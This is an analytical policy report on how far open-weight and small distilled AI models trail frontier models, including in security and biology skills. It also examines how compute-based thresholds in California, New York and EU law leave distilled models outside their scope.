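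$$\text{lag} = D - T(S)$$

Here S is the open model's score, D is the day its weights became public, and T(S) is the first day a publicly available closed model scored S or higher. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this method to the Progress Index, a scale the testing company Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time.

For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. The first closed model to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag keeps growing until a better open model comes out, so an estimate made just after a big release will look short.

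A short lag can hide a large difference in ability. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's other main scale, the Intelligence Index. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

All these figures also measure the age of the closed models that today's open models match. Using them to predict when open models will match today's frontier assumes that the next lag will be similar to the last one.

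### Open-weight models of any size

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier on this index by three months on average, or about 7 points, similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months and 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a slight widening.

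Individual releases vary more than these averages suggest, and the four below show no steady trend. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026.

Hardly anyone could run the leading models at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need around 1.6 terabytes of memory even with its parameters compressed to about four bits each. That is the combined memory of 50 of the largest gaming graphics cards.

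### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lag for home hardware. Assuming the same compression, it calculated that Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card could hold a model of up to 28 billion parameters, and that the newer RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500, could hold one of up to 40 billion. It then fitted separate trend lines to the scores of the best small models and the best models of any kind, and measured the average time between them.

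| Test | What it measures | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | very hard science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 |

Epoch summarises the lag as 6 to 12 months. The first frontier model to reach 74% on GPQA Diamond was o1, which scored 75% in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% seven months later, in July 2025. Distillation from a new open teacher can be quicker. R1's 32-billion-parameter student matched o1-mini's best score on the same test after about four months.

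The close agreement among the top three rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Intelligence Index at that time included both of the other tests. The longer lag on LM Arena may be closer to the lag in ordinary use. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Optimising a model for LM Arena is harder because users choose what to ask. But users' votes have problems of their own, and small models were also improving faster than the frontier on LM Arena, by 125 points a year against 80.

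The memory needed for long answers is another complication. Epoch allowed for 8,000 tokens of text at a time, but reasoning models were already averaging up to 20,000 per answer, which would raise the memory needed for the text from 6.6 to 15 gibibytes. On Epoch's other assumptions, an RTX 5090 would then have room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Users can run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, but it then runs considerably more slowly.

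### Small models in late 2026

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, fits on one gaming graphics card, according to Epoch. It scored 52 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). Willison (2026) noted that this put it one point behind GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion).

Estimating the lag requires comparing this score with those of earlier closed models on the same scale. Version 4.1.1 was a minor update of version 4.1, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that better grading had raised scores slightly. GLM-5.2's score rose from 51 to 53, so Qwen's 52 corresponds to about 50 on version 4.1.

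GPT-5.4, released around the start of March 2026, was the first closed model to score at least 51 on that version. Qwen3.8 27B was therefore five or six months behind at release, or a little more if an earlier closed model had scored 50. That is close to the 6.3-month lag Epoch had found a year before on an older version of the index. Qwen still trailed GPT-5.5, released in April, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored at 55.

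The best small models then seem to have improved little for three months. In November, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion parameters and can run on a MacBook. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that it scored the same as Qwen3.8 27B on version 5 of the index. If the two would also score the same on version 4.1, Inkling 2 Mini was more than eight months behind the frontier at release. Unless another small model has beaten both, the lag for home computers had grown to about nine months by early December.

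The next table gives version 5 scores from October to December 2026. Some come from Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026), which covers several of the smallest models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Weights | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | undisclosed | closed | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3,000 | open | 46 |
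| Claude Haiku 5.5 | undisclosed | closed | 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | undisclosed | closed | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | open | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 | open | 20 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA | 36 | open | 14 |
| MiniCPM5-15B | 15 | open | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 | open | 6 |

Size is again a poor guide to performance, since the 15-billion-parameter model scored nearly twice as high as one with 30 billion. Small open models can also cost more to use. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini cost $0.59 per task through its developer's own service, compared with $0.15 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Someone planning harm would probably care more about the lack of oversight on a home computer than about the price.

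### Why the real lag is probably longer

Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on one version of the index and 20 on the next. The leading closed models scored 63 and 58, so Qwen fell from 83% of the leading score to 34%. Part of the drop reflects stronger closed models released in between, but the tests also changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) says that 60% of version 5 uses questions or answers that it keeps private, so developers cannot train on them.

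Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a cleaner comparison because Artificial Analysis compared it with the leading closed models on both versions at about the same time. It trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5. The wider gap is consistent with open models ranking as high as they do partly because the questions are familiar. But version 5 also added harder and longer tasks, so its private questions may not explain the whole difference.

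GPT-5.4 and other closed models from early 2026 would probably also score lower on version 5, so Qwen's fall from 52 to 20 doesn't prove that it is years behind. But if they would lose less than Qwen did, as the results for Kimi suggest, the estimate of five or six months is too low.

Open models are particularly weak on long tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the new tests, has 70 research tasks that a model must complete on a computer, and a single failed check fails the whole task. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 34%. Most of the open models scored below 10%, including models far too large for a home computer. Open models also lagged further behind on a new kind of question. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, compared with four months on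 Epoch's general index earlier in the year.

Factual knowledge is another weakness, as earlier results for small students suggest. AA-Omniscience, part of the same index, rewards right answers and penalises confident wrong ones, so a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Artificial Analysis gives −6 for Qwen3.8 27B and −2 for MiniCPM5-15B, and describes knowledge as a relative strength of MiniCPM5-15B.

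### Lags in hazardous skills

A general index mixes many abilities, few of which have much to do with weapons or hacking. The most direct measurements of a hazardous skill are in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two large open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short security tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. In a 32-step attack on the main simulated network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than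 Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in security even when new.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it used only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked security skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks had no active defenders, which made them easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. But AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

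Two other organisations broadly agree. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its security index, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in security at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A model can be only months behind and still significantly weaker because in April 2026 models made what AISI calls some of the largest jumps in security ability it has seen.

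GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are far too large for a home computer, so the lag in hacking skill on one graphics card is probably longer than 4 to 7 months, though the figures don't measure how much longer. Specialised training could shorten the lag for narrow tasks, as it did for the 7-billion-parameter model that outscored o3 at recognising flaws in selected code. Developers can also lengthen it, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that model may lag longer in hacking than on a general index.

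The gpt-oss study gives one rough figure for biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, except at finding laboratory errors, less than four months after o3's release, but it is too large for a gaming card. Applying a general lag of 6 to 12 months to biological or chemical weapons would be guesswork, because small models are weak in factual knowledge and written tests are a limited guide to laboratory results.

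### Why new abilities reach large developers first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown give a general reason to expect a lag. Better chips and training methods steadily reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. More people can then afford to reach that level, and everyone gets a better model for the same money. They call these the access effect and the performance effect.

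Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of training a model to any given level of performance halves every year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in three years, and many more organisations could afford it. But a developer that still spends $100 million could then train a model that would cost $800 million today, and would stay ahead of those spending less. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors in computing will tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and that governments should prepare for those abilities to become widely available later.

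At that rate, the cost of training today's $100 million model would take about ten years to fall to $100,000. The measured lag for home computers is under a year because home users don't have to train anything. Alibaba pays for the training and publishes the weights, so the ability only has to fit into a model small enough to run at home, which distillation makes easier. Open weights therefore let an ability spread much faster than falling training costs alone would.

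### The frontier as an early warning

This argument gives governments a good reason to watch the newest models most closely, and to that extent the frontier-only view is right. If a dangerous ability usually appears in those models first, testing a handful of them can reveal it months before it becomes widely available.

The same argument weakens the claim that older and smaller models stay safe. An ability that triggers a warning in a frontier model will later spread to smaller ones. By the summer of 2026, a model for a home computer scored about as well as the best closed models of early March on one general index. If GPT-5.4 had crossed a danger threshold in a skill that this index tracks well, a 27-billion-parameter model would have been close to the same threshold by August. Fine-tuning on a newer teacher model's answers, as in the chemistry experiment, could bring it even closer.

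A defender could apply these figures to Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. With AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, large open models might match Mythos Preview's security skills between August and November 2026. Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months for home hardware gives October 2026 to April 2027. These dates are planning assumptions at best, because AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

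Defenders may also get no warning. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If they share what they find, defenders get more time than the public lag implies, but if a company keeps an ability quiet, nobody else is warned. Testers may not look for the ability that matters, or a small specialised model may acquire a narrow skill that no one has yet noticed in a frontier model. Small open models therefore need their own tests, especially after fine-tuning.

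### What defenders can do with the interval

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have similar ones without safeguards. Even a few months is useful in computer security, because companies can use a frontier model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences.

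Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Software makers can reduce this danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. His objection seems right for organisations with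 old equipment and few technical staff, for which even a nine-month interval is short.

Defences against biological and chemical weapons, such as new vaccines, better detection equipment and tighter controls on materials, can take years to build, so governments would have to begin while a frontier model's scores are still approaching the danger line. Developers of open models can also use the time before frontier performance reaches home computers, by adding each new frontier ability to the tests they run before their next release. According to The Next Web, the US government reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk under a voluntary White House framework, but reportedly does not yet review open ones.

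## How laws based on training compute treat distilled models

Governments can use the months before a frontier ability reaches small models to prepare, but their laws may not cover those models when they arrive. California, New York and the European Union identify the models of greatest concern by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, but distilling a small model from a larger one takes very little compute.

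### Why lawmakers count operations

Companies need to know whether a law applies to them, preferably before they spend millions on training. They can estimate training compute early because they have to reserve computing power before they start. Training compute also reflects both the model's size and the amount of training data in a single number. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) explains that the Commission cannot list every task that would make a model general-purpose. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability, but the most suitable one for now.

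SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, sets similar priorities for officials who review its definitions. They must consider how early and how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check the answer (*California SB 53 September 2025*, legal archive AGORA, 2025).

For many language models a simple approximation is enough:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

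C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a developer pretrains a 32-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reports for Qwen2.5. Someone else then uses that model as the student and trains it on 8 billion tokens of reasoning traces, an assumed figure close to two passes over the set DeepSeek used for its students.

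| Training | Tokens | FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 8 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.015% | 0.0015% |
| Pretraining | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 3.5% |

The student is below both the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations and the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. Distillation adds less than 0.05% to the model's total training compute. To pass even the lower threshold, the distiller would have to train the model on another 34 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as in its pretraining.

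### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but the definition doesn't mention a teacher's compute. The example student's training compute is 3.5% of the threshold, so the law does not cover it.

Fine-tuning a model that is already above 10²⁶ is a harder case. The law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. Someone who downloads another company's weights and adds a small training run therefore seems to fall outside the law, though this is not entirely settled. The law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's law, which uses nearly the same wording, applies to them.

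California's law leaves out smaller models, but legislators acknowledged in its text that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But these updates are meant to keep the definition of a frontier model in line with the frontier, which would tend to raise the threshold and leave distilled models further below it.

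### New York's deleted distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act once covered distilled models explicitly. The earlier bill, which AGORA reproduces as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or a model produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The bill counted training on a larger model's output as distillation, so training on the larger model's text alone would have qualified.

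An amendment has since removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million condition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after reaching an agreement with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and adopts a definition almost identical to California's. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The example student falls outside the amended law for the same reason it falls outside California's.

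The deleted clause would not have covered this student either. The bill measured the cost of the final training run at market prices. Under the Commission's assumptions about the speed of an Nvidia H100 card, the distillation would take about 860 card-hours. At $3 an hour, that is roughly $2,600, far below the $5 million minimum. The teacher also had to be a frontier model, and DeepSeek-R1 did not qualify because it cost far less than $100 million to train. Finally, the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models.

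The clause was aimed at a large company that distils its own flagship into a cheaper but still substantial model. Under the amended law, the company must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for the flagship, but the smaller version is exempt if its own training stays below 10²⁶. That is a real loss of coverage, but it has little to do with someone distilling a model on a few rented graphics cards.

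### The EU's rules on modified models

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The 32-billion-parameter base model is in the lower level. If its developer publishes it under a genuinely open licence, most of the documentation duties do not apply.

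Someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the example student, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 750 times what the distillation used. If the distiller cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a base model in the lower group becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, still about 22 times what the distillation used. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning will create no such duties and presents this as support for innovation.

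The Commission reasons that a modification using more than a third of the original model's training compute could change the model's risks in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the risks from smaller modifications. But only providers of systemic-risk models have to assess and reduce such risks. When the base model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, neither its developer nor the distiller has that duty.

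The rules on synthetic data hardly change the result. When calculating whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer must count the compute used to generate non-public training text, including text it later discarded. It need not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data or to train a teacher. R1 is built on DeepSeek's V3, which uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, according to its technical report. At two operations per parameter, R1 would need about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write 8 billion tokens. Even if the developer discarded nine answers for every one it kept, the total would still be about 35% of the threshold. With a closed teacher, the developer could not make this estimate reliably, because companies such as Anthropic do not publish their models' sizes.

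A company that distils its own systemic-risk model, however, may have the same duties for the small version as for the original. The Commission treats all of a provider's development of a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's life, and mentions distillation as one technique that makes the boundaries less clear. The guidelines do not settle whether the same duties apply if the small version had its own pretraining run.

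The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This power could cover an exceptional student model, but the Commission says that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability and expects the bar to change as models improve. A student that matches last year's most advanced models could therefore be as dangerous as last year's systemic-risk models and still not qualify on capability, because this year's models are better.

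The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, which would include the distilled models DeepSeek released in January 2025.

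### Is compute still a useful filter?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, is easy to measure, is known early and can be verified by outsiders, and that no other single measure does all of this as well. They accept that it is an imperfect proxy and would not use it alone to decide what a company must do. They want to use it as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination with little effort and leaves most developers alone.

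Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for laws to rely on compute thresholds. Newer models often outperform older ones many times their size. Better data, fine-tuning and tool use can improve a model with little or no extra training compute.

The distillation results are strong evidence for Hooker's argument. The Commission also accepts compute estimates that multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed in use. Assuming 50% use, as in the Commission's examples, s1's 26-minute training run on 16 chips used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is around one part in 280,000 of the compute used to pretrain the base model, yet the training nearly doubled the model's score on AIME 2024. The Commission expects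 a modification to make a significant difference once it uses a third of the original compute. That may be right, but much smaller modifications can also make a significant difference.

Heim and Koessler respond that a compute threshold only has to be good enough to decide which models to examine further. False alarms can then be corrected, since a company whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP can escape the extra duties if it shows the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. But nobody is required to examine the models that the threshold misses, such as distilled students. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold only partly solves this problem.

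Updating the threshold would not solve the problem. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the EU's figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. A higher threshold would keep the law focused on frontier models but leave small models even further below it. Hooker recommends thresholds that adjust as the field changes, which would have the same effect unless regulators also combine compute with other measures of risk, as Hooker also proposes.

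The threshold would have to be lowered to below 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to include the example student. It would then cover every other model of that size with similar pretraining, most of them harmless. There is some reason to cover them, since a student's ability depends heavily on its base model. But the duties would fall on the base model's developer, and distilling a stronger model into it would remain just as cheap.

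Compute thresholds are still worth keeping to identify the companies most likely to develop new dangerous abilities first, which is the purpose Heim and Koessler describe. But they are a poor basis for assuming that every model below them is safe.

### Testing capability directly

An alternative to compute thresholds is to test what a model can do. This would catch a strong small model however its developer trained it, and it would exempt a large model that turned out to be harmless. The main drawback is the skilled work required. A serious test for biology or computer security needs specialists and private questions, and testing an open model also requires fine-tuning it, as OpenAI did in its study of gpt-oss.

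Regulators can test only a few models directly. The unit that evaluates models for the EU had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. Regulators would therefore still need a quick way to choose which models to test, though it need not be based on training compute. The Commission says it may in future use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose, and regulators could also use them to choose open models for closer testing. They would need a separate benchmark for each hazardous field, because a high score in mathematics is a poor guide to ability in biology.

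Testing would still miss a student that someone trains but never publishes. It would also miss gains that a better teacher later makes possible.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Another option is to add the teacher's training compute to the student's, on the grounds that some of the student's ability came from the teacher. With R1 as the teacher, the example student would still fall below both thresholds. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only the 37 billion parameters used for each token. Adding this and R1's reinforcement learning to the student's total gives roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

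A much larger teacher would create the reverse problem. If its training had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, any model trained on even a handful of its answers would count as a frontier model. Many developers would train on such answers without knowing it, because chatbot text is now common on the public web. A minimum cost, like the $5 million in New York's earlier bill, would exclude trivial cases, but also nearly every student described here, since their main attraction is that they are cheap to train.

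The rule would also be hard to enforce. Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, and a company that used fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers would be unlikely to disclose it. The rule would probably work best when one company trains both models and knows how much compute each used. New York's deleted clause addressed roughly this case.

### Judging an open release by its worst use

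The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026, proposes that developers assess an open model by the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced misuser could draw out of it through fine-tuning. It sets the danger threshold lower for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot monitor an open model's use or withdraw the model.

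The result determines how the developer may release the model:

- Green: the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm.
- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages or to approved users only.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

The framework cites Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access through an API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Özcan and colleagues proposed a similar system in 2025, in which a developer would have to demonstrate safety before opening a model further. They pointed out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. A voluntary framework does not fix this, because competitors can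 skip the testing and delay that a cautious developer accepts.

This approach fits the evidence on distillation better than a compute threshold does, because it accounts for what a model could become after further training. One weakness for small models is that the framework directs developers to retest when they change a model's training data, methods or tools, but not when someone else releases a better teacher, even though a better teacher made a large difference in the chemistry experiment.

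The other weakness is the framework's scope. It covers open models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous fields, and recommends only light measures for those well below it. This is a sensible way to limit the work, and better than a limit based on size or compute. But it ties scrutiny to a moving frontier, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does, while the level of capability that makes a model dangerous stays roughly the same.

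Regulators could avoid this by setting a fixed capability level in each hazardous field, such as the level at which developers of closed models first judged they needed special safeguards. Any open model that might reach that level after fine-tuning would then need a worst-case test before release, however far the frontier had moved. The number of models to test would grow every year as small models improved, and regulators would have to pay for the tests or make developers pay.
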